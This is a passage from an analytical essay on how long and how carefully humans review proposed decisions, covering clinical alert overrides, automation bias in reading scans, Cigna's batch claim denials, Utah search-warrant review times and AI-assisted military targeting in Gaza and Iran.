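Some overrides of severe warnings turn out to be harmless. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts that a large teaching hospital's software had classed as very severe. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them, but pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of those cases. Nearly half of the alerts concerned one combination of blood thinners. The hospital had a higher override rate than the clinics with the kidney alerts, but its overrides were apparently much less worrying. However, a pharmacist may accept an override that a research panel would mark as inappropriate.

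*Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* likewise found that only one alert in eleven justified any action before the patient's next regular visit. The rest were irrelevant, or the doctor was already dealing with the problem. A doctor who read every such alert and judged each one perfectly would therefore override about 91% of them, only nine points less than a doctor who dismissed them all unread.

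Accepted alerts also need checking, because a physician can withdraw an order after an alert and then enter the same order again. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* describes many physicians doing this, so the study counted an alert as overridden if the same patient received an identical prescription within 48 hours. Counting only the first response would have recorded those alerts as accepted.

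Reviewers can show that a doctor ignored a warning she should have heeded, but it is less clear whether this harms patients, because most of the reviewed studies did not measure what happened to them. Of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review, five measured adverse drug effects, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more of these effects. O'Sullivan and colleagues likewise found clinical outcomes reported in only five of 44 studies. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019), a note on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, commented that such alerts had yet to improve clinical outcomes.

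### How long an alert stays on the screen

Chart review is slow, so some researchers have looked for a measure that software can collect automatically. In *Alert dwell time*, McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues (2015) proposed timing how long each alert stays open, a very small-scale form of review time, because existing measures had many limitations.

*Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (2019) measured response times for 1.2 million pop-up alerts at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. Hospital staff closed 67% of inpatient alerts in under three seconds, and 26% in under two. At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, three seconds is enough to read a dozen words. The researchers thought that many of the fastest responses were habits involving little conscious intention, but they could not rule out that clinicians recognised a familiar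 alert without reading it in full and made a real choice.

Clinicians spent a median of 5.2 seconds on patient-safety alerts and 2.6 seconds on the others, which mostly concerned missing data, billing and forgotten tasks. They may have taken safety more seriously, but safety alerts were also rarer and more likely to require typing or changing an order, which takes time whether or not the clinician thinks about the message.

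Duke also introduced a new alert for uncontrolled blood pressure during the study. The median doctor spent 10 seconds on it at first and 6 seconds from the third month onwards. Doctors may have started skipping the text, or just learned where the buttons were. The study could not link the time spent to any change in care. It also excluded drug-interaction alerts, because the system could not time them accurately, so its three-second figure doesn't explain the 95% override rate that Bryant and colleagues found.

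An experiment can measure time and accuracy separately. In *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance*, Baysari, Zheng and colleagues asked 127 university students to enter 60 prescriptions for fictional patients. Alerts appeared on 10%, 50% or 80% of the prescriptions, depending on the group. All the students then entered another 20 prescriptions and saw the same ten alerts. They had the information to tell which alerts pointed to a real error and were instructed to override the others.

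Students who had seen few alerts in the first round spent a median of 15.6 seconds on each alert in the second, compared with about 10 seconds for those who had seen many. The quicker students were no less accurate. The three groups responded correctly to 86.7%, 91.1% and 86.2% of the alerts, and time spent on an alert did not predict a correct response. If the same holds for doctors, training hospital staff to look at alerts for five seconds longer might not make their responses more accurate.

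This result may not hold for doctors, who know more than these students and see a far wider range of cases. Ten seconds is also enough to read a short message, while two seconds usually isn't, so the result is weak evidence about the fastest clicks at Duke. Baysari and colleagues had earlier followed doctors on ward rounds and noticed that they rarely read the alerts, which about half of all medication orders triggered. They also cite observations of doctors who overrode an alert but then discussed its content with the patient.

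Of the 33 doctors who answered the survey in *A Late Attempt to Involve End Users*, 30 thought the software produced too many alerts. One doctor claimed to read every alert, another claimed to scan them quickly, and a third doctor ignored them all and checked prescriptions as in the days of paper charts. The third doctor would have the worst possible override rate and dwell time, but may well have been the most independent of the three in making decisions.

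Recording what a clinician does after an alert is more informative than timing alone. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* tracked 616 alerts that stayed in primary care doctors' inboxes until the doctors chose to open them. After 33.8% of the alerts, the doctor went straight to the patient's record. The rate was 54.8% for alerts that recommended a medication and 28.1% for those that only gave information. Someone who opens the record has at least noticed which patient the alert concerns, but a doctor who already knows the patient well may not need to open it.

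### Wrong advice about scans

Researchers who know the correct diagnosis can tell whether a radiologist has followed a wrong one without measuring review time. In these experiments, they deliberately supply wrong advice, as in a planted-error test.

The best-known study is a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. With each image, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten images, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

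*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* examined a different mistake. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature, such as a normal variation in an artery, as a possible aneurysm (a bulge that can burst). The table shows how readers responded in both experiments, by level of experience.

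| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly, correct suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Brain scans rated unremarkable, false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The mammography figures compare wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice, so part of the 60-point drop among inexperienced readers is the loss of help from correct advice. The brain-scan experiment has the better comparison because the same readers also worked unaided, but each of its figures rests on only 30 readings.

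The mammography results also allow a rough estimate of how well readers chose which suggestions to override. A wrong rating after a correct suggestion was an override, so inexperienced readers overrode about 20% of correct suggestions and very experienced readers about 18%. A correct rating after a wrong suggestion was also an override, so inexperienced readers overrode at least 19.8% of wrong suggestions and very experienced readers at least 45.5%. These are minimums because some readers may have rejected a wrong suggestion and chosen another wrong rating. Very experienced readers therefore had a *d*′ of 0.8 or more, but inexperienced readers may have overridden wrong suggestions no more often than correct ones.

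In a third experiment, by Wang and colleagues (2023), 40 clinicians looked for a torn ligament in MRI scans of the knee. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), a paper on legal liability for AI, cites the study for its finding that automation bias caused 45.5% of the errors clinicians made with AI assistance. The same number appears in the table, but here it is a share of errors rather than a drop in accuracy, and it doesn't show whether AI made the clinicians worse overall. If clinicians made 100 errors without AI and 60 with it, and the AI caused 27 of the 60, the share would be 45% even though AI had reduced the total number of errors.

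Researchers have found similar effects with other kinds of images. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved results overall but misled its users on hard cases. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI support increased the chance of a right answer tenfold (presumably the odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold). Wrong advice made participants significantly less accurate than they were without help.

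A clinician who gives the same wrong answer as the AI isn't always deferring to it, though. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, counted automation bias whenever a trainee's answer matched the AI's incorrect suggestion. Some trainees might have made the same mistake without the AI, especially on difficult images. Finding out how many requires a reading without AI, like the one in the aneurysm experiment.

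*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainees why they had changed their initial reading of a mammogram after seeing the AI's output. Some said the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and a similar number said they trusted it more than their own first judgement. Others gave another reason or were unclear. A log would record the same change whether a trainee had re-examined the image or simply deferred to the AI. When trainees kept their rating but became more or less confident in it, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI.

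### Advice from language models

A language model can explain a suggested diagnosis fluently, which might make a wrong diagnosis more persuasive. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes this as plausible but reports finding no study that tested it directly. In several trials, the more obvious problem was that doctors underused good advice.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. The researchers randomly chose which physicians could consult a language model as well as the usual reference sources. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, and the difference was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it. Like Angelova and colleagues' judges, the physicians with access would probably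 have done better by following the advice more often. The researchers did not deliberately include bad advice, so the result does not show how the physicians would have handled it.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation, an AI system made suggestions while the physician was still asking questions and forming hypotheses. The paper reports a sign of over-reliance and cites other work in which doctors benefited more from language models after training in how to use them.

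However, some evidence from real clinics suggests that doctors do not simply adopt AI assessments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some doctors had help from a chatbot called PreA. If they had simply adopted its assessments, their notes should have differed from those of doctors without it. But a classifier was barely better than chance at telling the notes apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They call this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

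That seems too strong. If the chatbot usually wrote what a doctor would have written, copying it would be hard to detect. A doctor could also have adopted a few wrong assessments without noticeably changing the average. The trial is good evidence that the chatbot did not greatly change doctors' decisions, but testing whether they would have stopped its errors requires cases in which it made some.

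Drafted replies to patients raise the same difficulty. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes a study in which 49 health professionals rated ten replies by GPT-3.5 and ten by real doctors. They found the AI's replies more readable and more empathetic, but not significantly different in accuracy. A doctor skimming such a draft would notice its tone first, which doesn't indicate whether the advice is safe. The edit rate is a poor guide too, because a doctor who corrects the greeting but leaves a wrong dose has still edited the draft. Researchers have to plant errors in drafts and check whether doctors correct them before sending.

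### Why doctors treat the two kinds of advice differently

One difference is that prescribers see an alert after choosing a drug, whereas readers in the mammography experiment had the AI's suggestion while they were still deciding. It was easier for prescribers to carry on with the order, and for readers to agree with the AI. Baysari and colleagues' students had no habits from practice, but they were also drawn towards finishing the order. Their odds of responding correctly were 4.5 times higher when the correct response was to override the alert than when it was to cancel the prescription.

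Convenience cannot explain every case, however. Accepting a false aneurysm finding may create more work, because somebody has to investigate it. The inexperienced readers still accepted such findings, perhaps because missing a real aneurysm would be much worse than ordering an unnecessary scan.

Doctors have also learned to expect different things from alerts and diagnostic software. If only one alert in eleven calls for action, someone who dismisses them all unread will be right ten times out of eleven. In the mammography experiment, someone who copied every suggestion would have been right 38 times out of 50, and a commercial system would presumably do better than one that researchers had deliberately made less accurate. Both habits are reasonable on average, as was relying on the aid in Skitka's flight simulator.

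Better alerts would not necessarily break the habit, at least not quickly. In the student experiment, time and accuracy did not differ according to whether the first round had contained mostly relevant or mostly irrelevant alerts. Nobody had told the students which of their responses were correct. Baysari and colleagues point out that hospital doctors rarely find out either, so they mainly learn that overriding gets the prescription finished.

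The evidence on workload is mixed. In the study of kidney alerts, prescribers who triggered more than 20 alerts overrode 90.5% of them, while other prescribers overrode 70%. This is consistent with alert fatigue, but prescribers who trigger many kidney alerts probably also treat more patients with kidney disease, and may know better when to make an exception. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* found six to seven alerts per patient encounter, and clinicians acted on under 15% of them. Time alone is unlikely to be the problem. At Duke, the median clinician spent less than a minute a month on pop-up alerts, so the researchers suspected that the interruptions themselves were the problem.

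Doctors may also consider who will be blamed for a mistake. A prescriber who overrides an alert remains responsible for a treatment she chose herself, and in some hospitals a pharmacist will check it after her. A radiologist who rejects an AI finding leaves a record of having dismissed it, which will look very bad if the finding was real. If she accepts a false finding, she can blame the software, much as Albright's judges could cite an official recommendation. Both the prescriber and the radiologist work for the patient's care provider, unlike the doctors insurers employ to review claims, so their incentives may not carry over to other approvals. This explanation is the least tested of the four, since the experiments with wrong advice did not vary who would take the blame, and most of them involved no patient who could be harmed.

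## How short a review can be: insurance denials and search warrants

In 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. His insurer, Cigna, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was "not medically necessary". A Cigna doctor had signed the denial letter. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported in 2023 that she had denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month.

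Over two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way. According to internal documents, they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, or two and a half weeks' work for one person.

The number of denials alone limits the average review time, even if one doubts how Cigna measured the 1.2 seconds. A doctor who works eight hours a day for 20 days has 576,000 seconds. If she denies 60,000 claims in that time and does nothing else, she has an average of 9.6 seconds for each.

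### Signing denials in batches

These denials rely on a list called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". For each procedure on the list, Cigna has chosen the diagnoses that justify it. Software marks a claim for denial if its procedure and diagnosis codes don't match on the list. A doctor then signs the marked claims in groups. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica.

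At that speed each claim gets a fifth of a second, well below the documented average. But when one click covers 50 claims, an average doesn't show how long a doctor spent on any one of them. A doctor who takes a minute over a batch could in principle read one file for 50 seconds and ignore the other 49. Former employees said, however, that the doctors never saw the patients' files. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, also said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

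Muney openly gave cost as the reason. An ordinary denial goes through a nurse and then a doctor and can cost the insurer a few hundred dollars to process, so it was cheaper to pay small claims than to examine them. If Cigna's doctors had spent three minutes on each of the 300,000 denials, they would have needed 15,000 hours, the equivalent of about 47 doctors working full time for the two months.

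In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. At the time, it paid every claim for this test without looking at the file. Its officials estimated that listing the test would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and they went ahead. By the former employees' account, nobody examined the claims after the change either. The officials had changed what happened to unexamined claims, which is a clear case of the upstream control described earlier.

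ProPublica's figures include the number of denials but not how often a doctor looked at a marked claim and declined to deny it, so nobody can calculate an approval rate from them. They also don't show how many denials were wrong. Appeals would reveal only a few of the mistakes, since Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal.

### Cigna's answer and the lawsuit

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. When ProPublica asked whether the system let doctors reject claims without examining them, the company said this description was incorrect. It added that the reviews take place after treatment and so do not deny anyone care.

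This defence, that PXDX is a simple payment check, has some merit, because a doctor adds nothing by reading the file if a rule about matching codes settles the claim. Medicare and Medicaid, America's public health insurance programmes, also automatically stop payment for wrongly coded claims. But they don't use that system to refuse payment on medical grounds, and van Terheyden's letter gave a medical reason. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it for such a reason. Ron Howrigon, another former Cigna executive, also pointed out that the company had been paying these claims before the system existed, which is hard to reconcile with the system being a tool for speeding up payment.

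In July 2023, members of health plans that Cigna administers sued the company in federal court in California. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they accuse its doctors of using an algorithm to deny thousands of claims without meaningful medical review.

Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case proceed in March 2025. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), he allowed claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in plan members' interests), given that Cigna's own rules required a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. A ruling at this stage decides whether the allegations, if true, could support a case, so it is not evidence of what the doctors did.

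InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the judge also sided with Cigna on some points. He found that some claims were filed too late. After Cigna submitted an affidavit from one of its staff, he held that three of the six plaintiffs had no standing to argue that PXDX had denied their treatment. Patients evidently can't always tell from a denial letter which process produced it.

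No court has yet decided whether the reviews were adequate. Another plaintiff left the case on 12 August 2026, under a *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026), leaving two. On 24 August the two sides asked the judge to approve a new timetable, under which the plaintiffs would ask on 29 October 2026 to represent a class of patients (*Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026)). An earlier order sets the trial for 30 November 2027. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, which may show how often doctors refused to sign, if they ever did. A second class action over PXDX is under way in Connecticut.

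### Three minutes for a search warrant

Search warrants help show whether software is to blame for reviews this short, because no algorithm proposes them. A police officer writes a sworn statement, called an affidavit, saying what they want to search and why. A judge then decides whether it shows *probable cause*, roughly a reasonable basis for believing that the search will turn up evidence of a crime.

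Utah handles nearly all of its warrants electronically, and its system records to the second when a judge first opens an application and when she decides. In *Unwarranted Warrants?* (*Harvard Law Review*), de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025) analysed 33,465 applications from March 2017 to January 2020. Judges approved 93% at the first attempt and 98% eventually, excluding applications that officers withdrew. With withdrawn applications included, the figures are 90% and 97%. The table gives the review times.

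| Decision | Number | Fastest tenth took at most | Median | Mean | Mean without the 17 longest reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 0:57 | 2:50 | 14:23 | 6:47 |
| Denied | 2,195 | 2:33 | 6:54 | 108:48 | 20:51 |
| All, including withdrawn | 33,465 | 0:57 | 3:03 | 22:45 | 9:03 |

These judges approved warrant applications at about the same rate as Claude Code's users approve its permission prompts. Electronic forms can't explain the judges' speed, because short reviews predate them. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite a 1985 study in which researchers sat in on 84 warrant proceedings, which lasted a median of two minutes and 12 seconds.

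Fast, near-total approval also occurs when people review other people's work. If it proves that software made the decision, then it also proves that police officers, rather than judges, issue Utah's warrants. Some critics of the courts would accept that conclusion, but their complaint would then be about review in general, and having a person make the proposals instead of software would not resolve it.

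In at least some cases, the Utah judges did more than sign. They rejected about 6% of first applications. Some judges approved nearly everything while others in the same district approved less than 80%, and in one district the slowest judges took nine or ten times as long as the fastest. De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude from such differences that the process is not pure rubber-stamping, though they doubt that it catches subtler problems.

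The right approval rate is unknown because nobody knows how many warrant applications met the legal standard. Officers have good reason to submit only applications that are likely to succeed, and several told the researchers that they sometimes waited for a more favourable judge to come on shift. This resembles the self-censorship that Aghion and Tirole warned about, and it raises the approval rate without changing how carefully judges read.

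In April 2026 the Utah judiciary rejected the findings in a statement that appears in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026). It said that it had pointed out inaccurate data and problems with the method almost a year before publication, and that the researchers had chosen not to make its corrections. It also said that the average in its own data was about 12 minutes per warrant.

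The 12-minute average doesn't contradict the study. The study's three-minute figure is a median, although KSL NewsRadio called it an average. The study's mean is almost 23 minutes with every review included and about nine without the 17 longest, so 12 minutes falls between the two. With a 12-minute average, half of the reviews could still have taken three minutes or less.

The complaint about inaccurate data could matter more, although the judiciary's statement, as quoted by KSL, did not specify the errors. One possible error involves the software, which some judges said had logged them out in the middle of a review. If the clock restarted each time, the recorded times would be too short. The researchers found no sign of this, but they admit that the data they received would probably not have shown it.

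### Long affidavits and short reviews

If judges read affidavits from beginning to end, longer ones should take more time. Across the approved warrants, the correlation between word count and review time was 0.069, which means that differences in length account for about 0.5% of the variation in time. The correlation was 0.066 when the researchers counted only the words that set out the facts of the case.

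This result may be less damning than it looks, because a few extreme values can hide a correlation. One approval in the data took 43 hours, presumably because a judge opened the application and left it. In a regression that controlled for the type of warrant, the judge's background and other factors, every ten extra words were associated with about one extra second of review, and the link was statistically significant. That rate is equivalent to 600 words a minute, which is slow enough for people to scan for particular words. Judges may therefore take some account of length while skimming.

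The fastest approvals are better evidence because their times aren't inflated by windows left open and forgotten. Excluding drink-driving cases and resubmissions, the researchers found 1,863 warrants that judges had approved within a minute. The median affidavit in this group had 1,008 words, compared with 979 for approvals in general, so shorter documents don't explain the speed. In one case, an officer wrote nearly 2,700 words to justify entering at night without knocking, and a judge approved the application in 46 seconds. She would have had to read about 3,500 words a minute to finish it in that time.

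### A minimum-time test

That last calculation can serve as a general test. Let *W* be the number of words a reviewer has to read, *R* the fastest speed at which she could plausibly read them, and *h* the time she needs to open the case and enter a decision. The shortest time in which she could have done the reading is

*T* = *W*/*R* + *h*

If the log shows less than *T*, she did not read the material between opening the case and deciding it.

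The median affidavit has 979 words. Adults read non-fiction at about 238 words a minute on average, so the minimum review time is four minutes and seven seconds if *h* is set at zero, which favours the judge. Judges probably read legal documents faster than that. At 650 words a minute, the fastest speed that de Figueiredo and colleagues considered, the minimum is 90 seconds. A judge who approved this affidavit in 60 seconds did not read all of it, but a fast reader who took the median time of two minutes and 50 seconds might have.

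The researchers conclude that judges skimmed or only partly read at least half of the affidavits they approved, but this estimate depends heavily on the assumed reading speed. At 350 words a minute, the median affidavit takes 2 minutes 48 seconds to read, almost exactly the median approval time, so one would expect a figure of about half. At 650 words a minute, the share would be smaller, though the researchers still call it substantial.

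*W* is just as open to argument. A judge may reasonably skip an affidavit's standard wording and the passage on the officer's qualifications. The factual part has a median length of 465 words, which takes 43 seconds to read at 650 words a minute. Fewer than one approval in ten was that quick. To prove that a judge did not read an affidavit, a critic should therefore use the smallest defensible *W* and the highest plausible *R*, and test individual cases, since an average can hide a mixture of careful reviews and instant ones.

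The choice of reading speed hardly matters for Cigna. At 650 words a minute, a doctor could read 13 words in 1.2 seconds. Even a doctor who did nothing else all month would have had only 9.6 seconds per claim, enough for about 100 words. The remaining dispute is over *W*. If the doctor's job was to consider the patient's file, she did not do it in that time. If two matching codes settle the claim, as Cigna's account suggests, she had almost nothing to read, but then it is hard to see what her signature was for.

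### Where the test stops working

The recorded time includes anything the judge did after opening the application, such as answering the telephone or editing the warrant, so it is an upper limit on the time she spent reading. This makes short times stronger evidence of brief reading (unless the clock really did restart) and long times weaker evidence of careful reading.

Experts also don't need to read everything. Utah's drink-driving affidavits follow a template, and some differ only in the names, place and date. Judges approved them in a median of just under two minutes. A judge who has seen hundreds can go straight to the lines that vary, much as a doctor may recognise a familiar alert without reading it through. But leaving these cases out raises the median approval time by only 21 seconds, so they don't explain why approvals are generally so fast.

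A judge who recognises a familiar form can easily miss mistakes by looking only at the parts that usually matter. In one application, the officer had entered "a rose gold iPhone" in the field for the premises. The judge approved it in 39 seconds, apparently reusing the officer's wording, and the resulting warrant authorised the police to seize such a phone without specifying whose it was. The mistake was probably harmless.

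A reviewer may also have done the work before the recorded review time began. Police often submit several nearly identical applications when a crime involves a group of people, and a judge who has studied the first can fairly approve the rest in seconds. More than a third of the one-minute approvals had a near-identical counterpart in the data. But when the researchers removed every affidavit with such a counterpart, the median approval time fell slightly, from 2 minutes 50 seconds to 2 minutes 39 seconds, so repetition isn't the main explanation for the short times. Preparation matters much more in other settings. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city usually decided from a written report before the hearing began, so timing their five-minute hearings would have missed most of their work.

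The formula also applies only to written evidence. It would need adapting for photographs or maps, including those used for some of the military targets that officers reportedly checked in 20 seconds.

Even a review long enough for a full reading does not prove judgement. Utah's judges took more than twice as long to deny a warrant as to approve one. They may have thought harder about the doubtful cases, but they also had to type a reason for each denial, which takes time. The researchers advise against forcing judges to keep each application open for a minimum period, because officers would wait longer and judges might read no more than before.

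Van Terheyden's appeal suggests that a closer review does not guarantee a sound decision. A second Cigna doctor reviewed his case and upheld the denial. This time Cigna's letter referred to his medical records, which the company said showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. That reasoning would rule out coverage for almost anyone's first test. Seven months after the blood test, an independent reviewer read the same history and found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid the bill.

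## Military targets approved in seconds

Cigna's patients could appeal, but nobody can undo an air strike, so someone has to catch a wrong target beforehand. Israeli intelligence officers have said that in Gaza they sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a target. In 2026 the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran within a day, with AI software helping to choose them. Both militaries insist that humans make the decisions, but neither has published figures for how often its officers reject the software's proposals.

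### From nomination to strike

"Approving a target" can mean several different things. In outline, an AI-assisted strike goes through six steps:

1. Commanders decide what counts as a target and how many civilian deaths they will accept.
2. Software or an analyst nominates a person or a building.
3. An intelligence officer checks the nomination.
4. Planners locate the target, choose a weapon and estimate who else is nearby.
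5. A commander approves the strike.
6. A crew carries it out.

Armies may merge or skip some of these steps. An officer at step 3 has to judge whether the target is the right person or building. The commander at step 5 also has to judge whether the military gain justifies the expected harm to civilians. The review time for one step therefore doesn't cover the whole decision.

Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. If *a* is again the chance that a reviewer stops a wrong recommendation, the share of wrong nominations that survives three independent checks is

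(1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)(1 − *a*₃)

Three reviewers who each catch half of the errors would let only 12.5% through if they looked at different evidence. If all three consult the same record, they may all catch the same half and let the other 50% through. Later reviewers may also assume that the earlier ones already checked for errors.

Under American doctrine, commanders decide whether to strike and must distinguish military from civilian objects, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Target vetting, a separate process that checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate, is optional.

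### What the officers said about Lavender

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and Local Call. He had spoken to six Israeli intelligence officers who, according to Dawn, had all served during the Gaza offensive and been directly involved in using AI to generate targets. They described a system called Lavender, which scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how many suspicious characteristics they matched. People with high scores became potential targets. Fortune (2024) reports that the list held as many as 37,000 people at one point, and that the data behind the system included some civil defence workers.

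Early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping permission to adopt Lavender's lists. According to an extract in Longreads (2024), officers did not have to check thoroughly why the system had chosen someone, or look at the raw intelligence. One source said they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to check that the target was male. An officer quoted by Utrecht University claimed to have had "zero added-value as a human". According to Common Dreams, another source, B., told +972 that officers had done checks at first, but described the verification as lasting "just a few seconds".

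The officers knew that Lavender made errors in about 10% of cases. It occasionally marked people who had only a loose connection to militant groups, or none, according to the copy of the investigation in the AI Incident Database.

Checking 37,000 people for 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, so ten officers working eight-hour days could finish in under three days. A 10% error rate would mean that 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. These figures are illustrative. The 37,000 were people the system had marked, not people the army attacked. The 20 seconds comes from an officer's account of their own habits, and outsiders cannot tell whether the 10% held for the whole list.

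A longer review may have been possible. At half an hour per person, an arbitrary figure, the list would have taken 18,500 hours, or about 23 days for 100 analysts. The army may not have had 100 analysts to spare, but the length of the list alone did not require reviews of 20 seconds each. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) argues that Lavender might have been a useful place to start if the military had employed enough analysts to examine every name further. Fortune's account of the officers' reasoning mentions both the length of the list and how little most people on it mattered to the army.

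### Checking only that the target is a man

How the officers used the 20 seconds is more revealing than the figure itself, which has become the best-known detail of the investigation. An average adult can read about 80 words in that time, so by the minimum-time test an officer could in theory have read a very brief summary of the case, but according to the sources, officers often just confirmed the target's sex.

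An officer making that check can catch a woman whom the system marked by mistake, but not a man with no connection to any armed group, however long the officer spends on it. If 200 of the 3,700 errors were women and officers removed them all, they would have overridden about 0.5% of the nominations and caught about 5% of the errors. The other 3,500 people marked by mistake, all men, would still be on the list.

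The officers plainly deferred to the system on who belonged to an armed group, but why they did so is less clear. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, lists automation bias, pressure to produce and approve large numbers of targets, and tiredness as likely causes. But if commanders had told officers that they need not look at the intelligence, their orders also allowed short reviews, and training them to resist automation bias would not have helped much.

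+972 Magazine's follow-up article, *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, puts most of the responsibility on the people who gave the orders. Its sources said that officials had loosened the criteria for killing people in their homes and raised the number of civilian deaths they would permit, in some cases to hundreds for one senior target. A second automated system, "Where's Daddy?", tracked the people on the list so that the army could bomb them at home, often with their families, so even a perfect check of a man's identity would not have protected his children. The magazine had also reported that officers called themselves a rubber stamp. That is compatible with its argument that humans were in control, because the officers were approving individual targets under rules that more senior people had set.

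### The Israeli military's reply

In a statement that appears in International Business Times UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, the Israeli military called some of these claims baseless and denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives. It described its software as information management tools that help analysts gather and analyse intelligence, and said its rules require analysts to verify each target independently.

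Part of this reply is consistent with the officers' accounts. The military can require analysts to verify targets while officers under pressure verify only that the target is a man. The accounts conflict over whether Lavender produced a list of people to attack or only organised information about them. RUSI's commentary points out that even if the military's description is right, such tools would still count as decision support, and analysts would need to understand how the tools found the correlations they display.

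Opinio Juris finds that the two accounts are partly consistent but differ on whether anyone did further analysis between Lavender's output and the team that handled the strike. If someone independently examined the target at that point, the 20-second check would have been a formality near the start of a longer process. Otherwise, it may have been the only time anyone considered whether the target was a militant.

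Outsiders could not settle this, because the officers were anonymous and Fortune said it could not verify their claims. Six people with first-hand experience are still much better evidence than one, especially as they described their own conduct unfavourably. But their accounts cannot show how typical their units were, or whether officers checked more carefully later in the war. The military could answer both questions from its records, if it kept any.

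### A thousand targets in a day

The American military used the Maven Smart System in Iran. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), the data company Palantir built it under a $1.3 billion contract to combine satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. The system nominates and classifies targets and recommends weapons. With the help of Anthropic's language model Claude, it also ranks targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike.

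Software-drafted justifications weaken a kind of evidence that investigators would normally rely on. A written explanation in a target file used to show that a person had at least composed it. If software writes the explanation, a commander can approve a well-argued justification without having reasoned about the target at all, and the file will look more thorough than it did before.

The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026. It is less clear how many of them the software had proposed. According to Military Times, The Washington Post reported that the system generated hundreds of strike coordinates in that time. The Decoder puts the number of suggested targets at roughly 1,000. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.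 Without the total number of proposed targets, including those that commanders rejected, an approval rate cannot be calculated.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, has said that humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026). Nothing in the public record contradicts him, but he is describing formal authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense. His statement would be true whether commanders had rejected half of Maven's nominations or none of them.

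Bloomberg's investigation, quoted at length in Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026), found that staff had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets in a matter of days. In earlier conflicts, matching sites from the military's library of targets had taken weeks or months. A thousand strikes in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, nearly as short as the approval times in Gaza, but this is not the time spent reviewing each target, because commanders could approve targets before the war started and more than one person could work on them.

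Even "a matter of days" could mean very different review times per target, and nobody has published how many people did the reviewing. Two people working twelve-hour days would have had about three minutes per target over two days, while twenty people would have had over an hour per target over five days.

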